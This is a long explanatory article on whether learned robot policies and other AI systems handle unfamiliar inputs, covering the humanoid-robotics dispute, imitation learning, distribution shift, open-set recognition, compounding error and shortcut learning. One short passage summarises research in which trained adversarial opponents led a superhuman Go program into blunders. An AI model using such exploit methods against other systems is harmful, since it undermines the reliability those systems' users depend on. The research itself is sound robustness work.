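# Can current AI systems cope with the open world? Unfamiliar inputs and the dispute over robotics progress

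## The dispute and how today's robots learn

Most artificial intelligence in use today comes from machine learning. Engineers gather many examples and adjust a neural network until its outputs fit them. The range of situations in those examples, and how often each appears, is the network's training distribution. A kitchen, a street or a hospital ward is an open world because nobody can list all its objects, events and requests in advance. Whether systems trained on examples can cope with such places is an old question in AI. It now draws public attention because several companies are building human-shaped robots, or humanoids, intended for almost any manual job, and publishing videos of them folding laundry, tidying rooms and dancing.

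Sceptics offer an argument with four premises:

1. The world keeps producing situations that no training set contains.
2. Present systems are reliable only near their training data.
3. More data of the present kinds will not close the gap soon.
4. The celebrated demonstrations stayed near the training data.

They conclude that the demonstrations do not show open-world ability, and that current methods will not reach it soon.

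The two halves of that conclusion rest on different premises. If premise 4 is true, the demonstrations are poor evidence about unfamiliar situations, regardless of later progress. The forecast depends on the other three premises, of which premise 3 is the contested one. With "ever" in place of "soon", the argument would become a claim about what current methods can do in principle. Establishing that claim would require an explanation of why the methods must fail, since even a long run of failed robots would not be enough.

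### Who is on which side

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots, set out the sceptical case at length in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* in September 2025. He attacked the plan to have humanoids do human jobs as well as people and more cheaply, calling it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect this within decades. He thinks even a profitable humanoid with minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. His reason, which bears on premise 3, is that the recordings companies collect show how hands move but not what they feel.

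Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, has a different complaint. At Davos in January 2026, he argued that AI had mastered language because language is easy, and that the world still lacks domestic robots because the same systems do not deal with physical reality, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. In another talk that week, he said that no humanoid company "has any idea" how to make its robots smart enough to be useful, according to Stellar Moments' summary, *Yann LeCun* (2026). By April he was calling current AI "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). LeCun thinks these systems lack a world model, which would take the current state of the world and an imagined action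 and predict the state that would follow. A robot with such a model could compare several actions before taking any of them. LeCun wants to learn world models from video, so his criticism applies to one family of methods rather than to machine learning as a whole.

Jonathan Hurst co-founded Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit moves bins in warehouses. In October 2026, Hurst called the idea that more training data is the answer fundamentally flawed and said useful home robots were ten years away, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Frank Park, author of a standard robotics textbook, goes further in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), calling the leading design for robot AI "doomed to fail". Park is therefore making the "never" claim, at least about that design.

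On the other side, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has given the boldest dates. In January 2025 he said that a "ChatGPT moment" for general robotics was just around the corner, and a year later that it had come, according to Futurism's *Robots Have a Small Problem*. Asked in January 2026 how long humanoids would need to match human-level ability, he answered "This year", as Jacobs (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang is calling it*, though in the same session he called fine motor skill extremely hard. With less than a month of the year left, that forecast looks unlikely to come true. On 9 November Nvidia's own vice-president for robotics, Deepu Talla, told reporters in Seoul that robot brains are not yet up to precise work with five fingers and that considerable research remains (Kwon, 2026, *엔비디아 부사장 "자율주행·이동로봇, 초기 상용화 진입…휴머노이드는 아직"*).

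Elon Musk's dates for Optimus, the humanoid that Tesla is developing, are only slightly later. On an October 2026 earnings call, Musk said he expected to deliver the first robots to outside companies around the end of 2027, and listed the hands, durability and AI as unfinished (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). On 18 November he estimated that Optimus would need 12 to 18 months to learn to scrape, wash, dry and put away a dirty plate, which he said no humanoid can do today (Mancini, *Elon Musk Says ‘Pretty Much Everyone’s Going to Want One’*).

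Musk accepts premise 4. According to Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*, he told an audience on 10 October, "Any complicated looking robot demo, it's a canned demo," and added that the real test is to show a robot something it has never seen. He was talking about rivals' videos, so conceding the point did little to weaken his own case. In November, he said Tesla's own unscripted demonstration might still be a month or two away.

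Figure, another humanoid maker, aims to build what its chief executive calls, in a line Brooks quotes, one robot "with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, report experiments with a model from Physical Intelligence, a startup that builds AI models for robots. They describe "strong signs of compositional generalization", meaning that the model does new tasks by recombining skills learned in others. They also concede that earlier models of this type could not solve new tasks and often struggled even with instructions from their own training. So an optimistic company accepts premise 2 for nearly everything before its latest model. One of the new model's results is also in doubt. The robot nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, supposedly without training on that task, but the company then found small amounts of relevant training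 data that may explain the result, Newsroom America reports.

Many roboticists take a middle position. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that people, himself included, "are not very good at judging progress in robotics". Robots can perform acrobatics that few humans could manage, yet picking up a Coke can is very difficult for them. Russ Tedrake of MIT, like the optimists, argues for large-scale data collection and large pretrained models, but he told Quanta Magazine that "robots are still bad, and it will take time". Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, told the same magazine that the present approach had gone surprisingly far, but that even an internet-sized store of recorded positions would very likely leave more work to do.

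Nearly all of these people have a financial stake in the answer. Huang sells the chips and Musk sells the robots. LeCun's new company has raised more than $1 billion to pursue the alternative, and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who would rather wait for legged ones. It seems reasonable to give extra weight to remarks that go against the speaker's business interests, and by that test Hurst's and Talla's remarks count for more than Huang's or Musk's.

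Nobody in this group disputes premise 1, but the optimists have at least four replies to premise 3. Deepak Pathak of the startup Skild concedes that robotics has no equivalent of the internet to train on, but he expects a "data flywheel" in which robots at work generate the data that improves them, so the first company to deploy wins (Fortune, 2026). However, the robots must be useful enough to deploy before they can generate that data. Tesla lacks a working fleet to learn from and plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that will only practise. Lambert reports that Tesla calls this an Optimus Academy. Figure is counting on first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. Physical Intelligence mixes many kinds of data, including bad runs, and labels each one carefully. To judge any of these replies, readers need to know what a robot's training data consists of.

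### How a robot learns from people

The basic method starts with teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. One common rig has two copies of the arm, so that the second follows wherever the person moves the first; another uses a virtual-reality headset with hand controllers. The operator performs a single activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds, hundreds of times over, while a computer stores the camera images and the movements. Engineers then train a neural network to produce the recorded movements when it receives the recorded images. This is imitation learning, and the resulting program, which turns what the robot senses into movements, is a policy. (Companies also use teleoperation to do the job itself. The home robot Neo, from the company 1X, still needs a remote operator for most tasks.)

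Brooks reproduces an account of the method by the roboticist Benjie Holson, who says it has worked on tasks that hand-written programs couldn't handle. A wooden block can lie on only one of six sides, but a towel can bunch up in endless ways, and no programmer can write a rule for each. Holson also points out that the recordings don't include wrist forces or touch, and that the operator can do little more with the fingers than open and close them. He guesses from videos that the precision is one to three centimetres. Robots can handle towels and T-shirts despite these limits.

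A policy trained only on towels has no information about cups. Google DeepMind introduced a remedy in 2023, the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Engineers start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on huge quantities of images and text, and train it further on robot recordings until it outputs movements. In Quanta Magazine, Parada gives the example of a person who says "I'm thirsty." The robot can work out that it should find a drink and pick it up, steps that an engineer would once have had to program. The model gets its general knowledge from web data and its motor skill from the robot recordings, which are much scarcer.

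Robots do somewhat better after fine-tuning, which is further training of a general model on data for one task or place. In September 2025 Holson published a list of 15 household challenges, and within about three and a half months Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them. For turning a sock inside out, the company fine-tuned its model on 176 successful examples, around eight hours of recordings. Its robots still succeeded on 52% of attempts across the challenges and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of them, according to Understanding AI. The same article describes a robot that takes boxes off a shelf in a Chinese pharmacy warehouse, which its maker, Galbot, had to train again for every new item. The sceptics' worry in premise 3 is that if each sock and each box needs its own training, nobody can ever collect enough data to cover the world. This is why there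 is interest in models that work without fine-tuning.

### From "put the cup in the sink" to a moving arm

Ai and colleagues' model, π0.7, has about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Four billion belong to a vision-language model from Google, and 860 million to an "action expert" that produces movements.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the cup in the sink. The policy receives that instruction, the position of every joint, and current and recent images from several cameras, including ones on the wrists. A second network of the same design breaks the request into steps and passes the first, "pick up the cup", to the policy. This doesn't specify how to grip the handle, so an image generator can add a picture of the near future, showing the same counter with the gripper closed around the cup. Labels in the prompt specify the desired performance, such as a quality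 of five out of five and no mistakes. Because the training data included clumsy and failed runs marked as such, these labels steer the policy towards imitating the good ones.

The vision-language model converts all this into internal numbers, which the action expert uses to generate an "action chunk", a short series of commands to the arm. The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them into one coherent movement, a technique called flow matching. Flow matching is useful because some operators will have reached for cups from the left and others from the right, and a network that averaged the two could drive the gripper straight into the cup. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, takes new images and computes another chunk. Once it holds the cup, the instruction changes to placing the cup in the sink, and the cycle continues until the gripper opens.

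Training adjusts the network so as to maximise, approximately and on average over the recordings, the quantity

log π(a | o, C)

where π is the policy, a the recorded movements, o the observations and C the prompt. In words, the recorded movement should be as probable as possible given what the robot sensed and what somebody asked for. The formula has no term for whether the cup reached the sink; success enters only through the labels and the choice of recordings. Nor has it a term for kitchens that are missing from the data. Faced with a mug frozen to the counter, the policy can only draw on whatever likeness the network has found between that mug and recorded ones. Premise 2 has its mechanical basis here, and so does the optimists' hope, because a network trained on enough variety may find likenesses that hold a long way out.

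The design also illustrates LeCun's objection. Physical Intelligence calls its image generator a world model, but the generator produces an image of the result the robot should aim for rather than predicting what a proposed movement would cause.

### Why walking and dancing came first

In 1988 Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University observed that computers match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they match a one-year-old at walking and grasping, a paradox that KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* revisits. Robots have since improved far more at walking and running than at grasping. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, while the fastest entrant a year earlier took more than 20.

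Robots now learn to walk mostly in simulation, through reinforcement learning. A neural network controls a simulated body, each attempt is scored, and over an enormous number of attempts, training shifts the network towards movements that score well. The simulator needs a good model of the robot, which its builders can supply because they designed it, and of the ground, which is simple to model. "The floor doesn't do anything," robotics executive Brian Machado told Understanding AI. Engineers can therefore generate as much practice as they like without a person in a headset operating the robot. Hardware has also improved, with springy electric motors that let robots survive stumbles that used to break them.

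A pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water each respond differently to a grip, and a simulator has to reproduce each response accurately. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* lists friction and squishy materials among the details that cause tasks that are easy in simulation to fail in reality. Learning from human demonstrations avoids that problem, but handling depends heavily on force, and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that many of the signals needed to control force intelligently are absent from video and demonstration data. Parada acknowledged that VLAs basically learn to move between defined poses. Poses don't specify how hard to grip, which would differ greatly between an egg and a steel copy of it.

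Moving slowly avoids some of this difficulty. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compares it to pushing a chair with a car. If the car moves slowly enough, the driver needs to control only its position, not the force. This is partly why Atlas, the Boston Dynamics humanoid, moves slowly while it grasps car parts but glides when it touches only the floor. Doors are difficult because a robot has to walk and handle something at the same time. When Quanta Magazine asked in early 2026 whether Digit could manage any staircase or doorway, Hurst answered, "Not reliably."

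## What "out of distribution" and "open world" mean

### How the world can differ from the data

Suppose a robot clears a kitchen counter. From recordings made in one home, it has learned to put each thing in the cupboard, the fridge or the bin. Let x stand for what the robot receives, meaning its camera images and the instruction, and y for the right response. The recordings come from a distribution P(x, y), and the robot later works under a distribution Q(x, y). If Q differs from P, there is a distribution shift. P splits into two factors, and so does Q:

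P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) describes which response is right for that input. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines the standard kinds of shift by letting one factor change while the other stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right responses don't, so Q(x) ≠ P(x) while Q(y | x) = P(y | x). For example, the family buys blue mugs or starts cooking by lamplight, but mugs still belong in the cupboard. In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the right response changes. If the family decides to keep its empty jam jars, a jar that looks the same as before now belongs in the cupboard instead of the bin. A new class is a response that the training data lacked. For example, someone leaves a hearing aid on the counter, and it belongs in none of the robot's three places.

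The remedies differ, which matters for premise 3. Recordings from ten thousand kitchens would probably cover blue mugs and lamplight. But a robot can't learn from them that this family keeps its jars, because other families throw identical jars away, so somebody has to tell it. If the robot takes instructions, "keep the jars" becomes part of x, and the robot may only have to understand a sentence.

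Concept shift is defined by comparing the right responses to the same input in training and in use, so the definition applies only to inputs that occur in both. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definitions fail where training and test inputs do not overlap, which is the case sceptics care about most. That paper and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) both propose pairing training inputs with nearby test inputs and comparing the responses within each pair. This requires someone to choose a measure of distance, which determines, for example, whether a hearing aid counts as closer to a coin or to a grape.

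"Out of distribution" is a matter of degree, since it covers inputs that P would produce rarely as well as those it would never produce. Events that are rare individually can be common when taken together. If there are 1,000 kinds of odd event, and each independently occurs in one task out of 10,000, the chance that a given task includes at least one is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or nearly 10%. These events make up the long tail, and a robot that handled only the ordinary cases would encounter them several times a week.

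### Closed worlds and open worlds

A standard image classifier chooses from a fixed list of categories. Its last layer gives each category a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%. If the list is cupboard, fridge and bin, the classifier has to divide that 100% among the three even when the picture shows a hearing aid. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) attributes overconfident errors on new kinds of objects to this design. The assumption that the list is complete is called the closed-world assumption.

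The computer scientist Walter Scheirer and colleagues introduced open-set recognition, in which test images may come from classes that nobody could list beforehand. The classifier should reject these images as unknown. Training on internet data has not removed the difficulty. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that vision-language models, the type of model on which VLAs are built, were still vulnerable to unknown classes.

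Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, give a formula for how far a classifier overreaches. Let f(x) be its score for "mug", counted only where it would call x a mug. Let O be the "open space", the region farther than some chosen distance from every mug in the training data, and let S be a larger region that contains both O and the training mugs. The open space risk is

R = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

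In words, it measures what share of everything the classifier would call a mug lies far from any mug it has seen. For classifiers whose scores fall with distance from known examples, Bendale and Boult prove that a strict enough threshold makes this risk arbitrarily small. But at zero risk the classifier may hardly generalize, because it accepts only mugs that nearly match those it has seen. A household robot faces the same trade-off, since one that refused everything unfamiliar would be safe but not very useful.

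Rejecting unknown inputs is only the first step in their definition of open-world recognition. Those inputs are then labeled (by people, in their work), and the system adds the new classes to the ones it already knows. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) likewise calls it a closed-world assumption that a model stays fixed once in use.

Roboticists use "open world" differently. Physical Intelligence claimed "open-world generalization" in the title of its paper on π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, and meant roughly that the robot could do its jobs in homes it had not seen. That is a demanding test, but a robot could pass it without recognising that something was unknown or learning anything from it. A basic VLA has no output for "unknown", so its action expert produces some movement whatever the cameras show. Both sides of the dispute over whether robots work in the open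 world may therefore be right by their own definitions.

### Novelty, ambiguity and chaos

Chaos, ambiguity and unfamiliarity are separate difficulties, though sceptics often list them together when describing the real world. A system can handle one while failing at another.

What counts as novel depends on the agent. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) calls novelty "an agent-specific concept". In an example from *NovelGym* (2024), flipping the layout of a room is a novelty for a robot that navigates by an assumed floor plan, but may not be for one that measures its surroundings with lidar, a laser sensor. In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020), Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues define a state of the world as novel if it differs from every state experienced so far by more than a chosen threshold. They apply a similar test to sensor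 readings, and ask separately whether the agent itself registers anything new. The results can differ. For example, a damp towel may look exactly like a dry one to a camera, so the robot's images would not show the change.

Novelty does not always hurt performance. Boult and colleagues tested a simulated controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. When they changed gravity within reasonable limits, the controller did just as well, even though it still used the old value. When they added a steady sideways force, its performance fell because the correct push was now different. For a robot, then, how strange a scene looks matters less than whether the right movement has changed.

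A situation can be ambiguous even when nothing in it is new. If someone says "I'm thirsty" in a kitchen the robot knows, they may want water or tea. The robot should ask which, whereas a robot that lacks a skill needs more training. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that separates the two cases. It samples several possible movements, predicts the result of each, describes the results in words and has a vision-language model choose among them, with "none of the above" included as an option. A statistical method called conformal prediction turns the model's scores into a set of plausible options. If the set contains one movement, the robot acts. If it contains several, the robot asks the user which one they meant, and if it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks for a human correction to learn from. In ambiguous situations, this system did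 30% better than methods that used the model's confidence without adjusting it.

The method guarantees that the set contains the right option with a probability the user chooses. But this holds only if the calibration examples come from the same distribution as the situations the robot will meet. So the method handles ambiguity well in familiar settings, but its guarantee may not hold in unfamiliar ones.

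Chaos, in the strict sense, means that small differences grow until they ruin a prediction. The atmosphere is the classic example, yet AI forecasts it well. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network on decades of weather records, and its forecasts stayed skilful for about nine days. They argue that such models succeed partly because their data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, where errors grow quickest. When they ran the published Pangu-Weather model in one-hour steps instead of 24-hour steps, its forecasts stayed skilful for 2.0 days, down from 9.3. Although the same family of models can manage the atmosphere's chaos, it has failed on novel events called "gray swans", extremes more severe than any in the records.

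Newer results soften that contrast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with the main European physics-based forecast on tropical cyclones. The best AI model, FGN, forecast the storm's position more accurately for about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025, though it still tended to underestimate peak winds. Cyclones are rare in the training data but not absent, so these results are better evidence that AI can handle rare events than that it can handle unprecedented ones.

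People also call an environment chaotic when other agents interfere, like a toddler who keeps pulling socks out of the basket. Sony's table-tennis robot, Ace, copes with a fast opponent trying to beat it. Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) reports that Ace won three of five matches against elite players in April 2025 and lost both of its matches against professionals, but has since beaten professionals too. Its environment is otherwise closed, since it plays one game under fixed rules, on a court that Sony built, with nine cameras around it, as Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026) describes.

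An opponent can also create novelty inside a closed world. The rules of Go determine every legal position, and the program KataGo plays at a superhuman level. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that beat it in more than 97% of games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). These opponents played Go poorly but led KataGo into serious blunders, presumably by reaching positions it had rarely encountered against competent players.

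### One T-shirt, six kinds of novelty

For robots, "unfamiliar" needs to be divided further. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies changes to a base task by what they affect. A change is visual if it alters the robot's first images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if it alters how an expert would move. One change can be all three. The paper distinguishes 22 axes within these groups, which the table below reduces to six. In the base task used here, a two-armed robot has learned to fold dry adult T-shirts laid flat on one white table.

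| Axis | One step away from training | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A wooden table of the same height in another house | Images |
| Object | A child's T-shirt, half the size | Images and movements |
| Wording | "Get this ready for the drawer" | Instruction |
| Task | "Roll up the T-shirt" | Instruction and movements |
| Object state | The same T-shirt, damp | Movements, perhaps with no visible sign |
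| Robot body | Longer, heavier arms mounted at the sides of the table | Images and movements |

It is easy to misjudge how far a situation is from a robot's training. A table ten centimetres lower looks like a minor change of place, but it alters every grasp. "Get this ready for the drawer" is new wording, but it is also ambiguous, since some people roll their T-shirts. If a T-shirt is the only thing on the table, the robot may fold it whatever the instruction. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene fixed while replacing the instruction with other targets, arbitrary nouns or unrelated sentences. They found that completing a task does not show that a policy followed the words. To test wording properly, an experimenter has to offer the robot a choice, for example between a T-shirt and a towel.

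Success along one axis is weak evidence about the others. Gao and colleagues ran 885 trials with open-source VLAs. Except when the camera moved, the models generally coped better with purely visual changes than with changes that required new movements. Most did poorly when the instructions changed, despite their training on language. Across models, the average correlation in performance was 0.84 between visual axes but 0.02 between axes from different categories. These figures are rough because they come from only a few models, but they don't support inferring that a robot that folded a T-shirt in a new house could also roll one up. The trials also mostly changed one thing at a time, whereas moving to another home changes the table, the clothes, their condition and the owner's way of talking all at once.

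### What counts as unseen

All of this assumes that somebody knows what was in the training data. That is easy for a T-shirt robot and one table, but not for π0.7, which learned from many robots, videos of people and the web. Ai and colleagues concede that they cannot say definitively which tasks their model had seen. They can list the tasks they deliberately collected data for, but a related skill may appear under another label, or may have occurred by accident while a robot was doing something else, as with the air fryer.

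They then argue that this matters less than it seems. A model may succeed at a new task mainly by "remixing" skills from other situations, which they consider the essence of compositional generalization. Opening a door, gripping a potato and pushing a drawer shut are old skills, and cooking a potato in an air fryer puts them in a new order. The practical benefit is much the same whether the behaviour is truly new or a new combination of old parts, because the owner can ask for the task without anyone recording hundreds of demonstrations of it.

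This seems right as an account of what customers need, but it makes the dispute hard to settle. If every success can count as a recombination of something in the data, no result could disprove premise 2, that systems are reliable only near their training data. A sceptic can say after each success that the data contained the necessary elements, and after each failure that it didn't, so "near" just means "wherever the system worked". Optimists can likewise blame any failure on a missing element that the next batch of data will supply.

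This can be avoided by fixing the measure of distance before the trial. Boult and colleagues' definition requires a measure and a threshold, and they add that in general only an "oracle" with the full record of experience could apply it. They also warn that any procedure for generating novelties defines a closed world of its own. A published list of surprises for robots would be such a world, and developers could train on it.

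Researchers can still test the claim by removing training data. Two studies did this with CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images most similar to the test images. Performance fell, but similarity could not fully explain how well CLIP did. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) was stricter, training only on natural photographs and testing on other styles, such as sketches. It concluded that web-scale training had largely created an illusion of generalization. Losing the closest matches seems to hurt less than losing a whole style. This is roughly what premise 2 predicts, and the studies could have found the opposite.

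Ai and colleagues tried something similar. When they removed the fifth of their robot data with the most varied tasks, the model did much worse on unfamiliar short tasks than when they removed a random fifth. Variety clearly helps, but the experiment cannot show whether the varied data taught the model to recombine skills or simply contained more of the skills it needed. In another test, the model had to reverse a pattern in the data, such as moving food from the microwave to the fridge when the robot recordings for that task went only the other way. This test requires only one well-documented pattern, not a complete inventory of the data.

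Other fields have the same problem. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) could not establish whether two families of language models had been trained on its "out-of-distribution" test sets, because the detection methods were mostly inconclusive. For software agents with internet access, an unfamiliar task can become familiar during the test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether such an agent can do a kind of task or has looked up that particular instance.

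### Whether people meet the standard

Nobody has a complete record of a person's experience either. An adult who uses an air fryer for the first time has already opened thousands of doors and drawers, and people call using the fryer intelligent without asking for proof that the parts of the task were new. If the standard is success at something unrelated to all earlier experience, humans have not been shown to meet it, and it is hard to see how anyone could test them.

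Unfamiliar conditions also cause trouble for human experts. Mayuka Taira, a professional who lost to Ace, said she could not sense which shots the robot disliked because she could not read its reactions. Years of play had taught her to use a signal that the robot did not give. Yet according to Futurism's *New AI-Powered Robot Can Destroy Human Champions at Ping Pong*, Peter Dürr, who leads the Ace project, told Reuters that professionals are still very good at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses, and that his team is still working on this. Similarly, human Go experts learned the trick against KataGo well enough to beat it consistently, while versions of KataGo trained against the attack remained vulnerable.

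A fairer standard would therefore be Bendale and Boult's definition, which requires a system to notice that something is unknown, find out what it is and learn it. People often do this, partly by asking. Vision-language models are worse at it by default, and *CLARA* (2026) found that without specific guidance they tend to overestimate how well they have understood a vague command.

Direct comparisons between people and robots are scarce. Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced teleoperators to fold shirts with a large two-armed robot that none of them had used for this task. The teleoperators succeeded about 80% of the time, as did π0.7, a policy trained without any laundry data from that robot. The study measured only first attempts. A person would normally improve over an afternoon, but the policy would stay the same until someone retrained it.

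## The argument that learned systems fail on unfamiliar inputs

### Why surprises don't run out

Both sides accept premise 1, that the world keeps producing situations that no training set contains. They disagree about how much new data helps. Suppose that odd events in homes come in four groups. Ten kinds each occur in one task out of 1,000, a hundred kinds each occur in one out of 10,000, a thousand kinds in one out of 100,000, and ten thousand kinds in one out of a million. Each group then produces about one odd event per 100 tasks. If a company records tasks at random, and one recording of an odd event is enough to learn from, the number of surprises falls like this:

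| Tasks recorded | Unrecorded odd events per 100 later tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 |

After the first 10,000 recordings, removing roughly one more surprise per 100 tasks takes ten times as much data each time. The real figures are worse because policies usually need more than one example.

However, the table only counts events that are missing from the data, and a robot may still handle some of those. A robot that has never encountered a hearing aid might pick it up the way it picks up other small objects. Premise 1 therefore implies failure only if premise 2 is also true.

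A robot can also call for help. The roboticist Ken Goldberg points out in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that Waymo's driverless taxis rely on remote staff in unfamiliar circumstances. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose parcel-sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. These machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and still meet cases they can't handle, yet customers use them. This works because a dropped parcel can wait for a person, but it wouldn't work for a robot that dropped a pan of hot oil.

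### How small errors grow

The oldest mathematical support for premise 2 comes from work on imitation learning. A robot's movements determine what its cameras see next, whereas an image classifier's answers don't affect which photograph it receives next. If the gripper stops a centimetre short of a cup, the next image may show a position that no teleoperator recorded, and the policy becomes more likely to make a second mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast such errors can build up.

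Let T be the number of steps in a task. Let ε be the average chance per step that the policy departs from its teacher's action, measured in situations that the teacher reached. Each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the step went wrong. Then

expected cost of the copy ≤ expected cost of the teacher + εT²

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a policy that matches its teacher 99.9% of the time could still get as many as 0.001 × 100² = 10 steps out of 100 wrong on average. This can happen if the policy gets the first step wrong in one run out of ten and otherwise copies the teacher perfectly wherever the teacher went. Its error rate along the teacher's path, averaged over the 100 steps, is 0.1 / 100 = 0.001. But in the bad runs it never recovers and gets all 100 steps wrong, so the average is 0.1 × 100 = 10 wrong steps per run.

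A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They repeatedly ran the policy, asked the expert for the right action in every situation it reached, added those answers to the data and retrained. The extra cost is then roughly uεT, where u is the most that one wrong step can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover at once, u is about 1 and the extra cost is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure.

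That comparison makes DAgger look a little better than it is. Its ε is measured on the situations that the policy itself reaches, which are more varied than the teacher's, so keeping it at 0.001 is harder. And u can be as large as T when a mistake can't be undone. A robot that nudges a cup aside loses only a moment, but if it knocks the cup onto a stone floor, the rest of the task is ruined, and having learned how to recover won't help. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case DAgger cannot improve on plain copying.

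Robots have an additional problem because their actions are continuous. A robot's joint can take any angle, whereas a language model chooses its next word from a fixed list. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that for some tasks, the error of a simple policy trained to copy an expert grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even when the physical system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away by themselves. The proof uses two possible machines, each with its own expert, and recordings that don't reveal which machine the learner has. Any policy that copies the expert closely enough to match the recordings will make one of the two machines unstable.

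The same work suggests why recent robots do better than this. The proof covers policies that give one smooth, predictable response to each situation. In a simulation built to be difficult, plain copying drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which refines random numbers into a movement much as flow matching does, drifted less, and committing to chunks of four or eight actions at a time helped further. (Sending no commands eventually beat every learned policy, because the system was stable without them.) π0.7 uses both flow matching and action chunks. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain copying can work if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the ideal path. Compounding error is therefore a real danger for imitation learning, but its size depends on choices that engineers can make.

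### When the scene gives away the task

A policy can also go wrong from the first step because it has learned to rely on the wrong cue, a problem researchers call shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies in a simulated scene to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The policies were trained on Open X-Embodiment, which pools more than a million recorded episodes from many separate projects. The data included both tasks, but in recordings from different projects. Each project tends to record a few tasks in a few settings, so a network can often guess the task from how the room looks, without using the instruction.

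Xing and colleagues derive a formula for how much the setting gives away. Take two sets of recordings that share no tasks and no camera viewpoints. On a scale from 0 (the viewpoint reveals nothing about the task) to 1 (it reveals everything), the link between viewpoint and task is

4 / (D + 4)

where D is the variety inside the two sets, measured in bits and added up over tasks and viewpoints. With one task and one viewpoint in each set, D is 0 and the link is 1. With two tasks and two viewpoints in each set, in every combination, D is 4 and the link falls to 0.5. With eight of each, it is 0.25. If the sets overlap, it can fall further.

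They then tested the idea on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0, Physical Intelligence's first model, on one object filmed from one camera position and another object filmed from a second position. When they swapped the pairings, the robot succeeded only 20% of the time and often went for the object that had been paired with that camera position in training. Adding recordings of a third object from both positions raised success to 75% and eliminated the shortcut. But the wrong kind of variety can reduce success. In a simulated test with a smaller model, they raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten while giving each task its own viewpoint, and success in new combinations dropped to zero.

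Better-known models take shortcuts too. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. When they deleted the instructions, π0.5 still completed 51.7% of the tasks, down from 96.9%, and OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.1%. When they asked for a different but feasible task in the same scene, π0.5 did it in 13.2% of trials and did the old task in 60.9%. Removing the old task's object from the scene raised average success on the new tasks from 20% to 40% across three models. The models were able to do more of the new tasks than they had first completed, but the familiar object distracted them.

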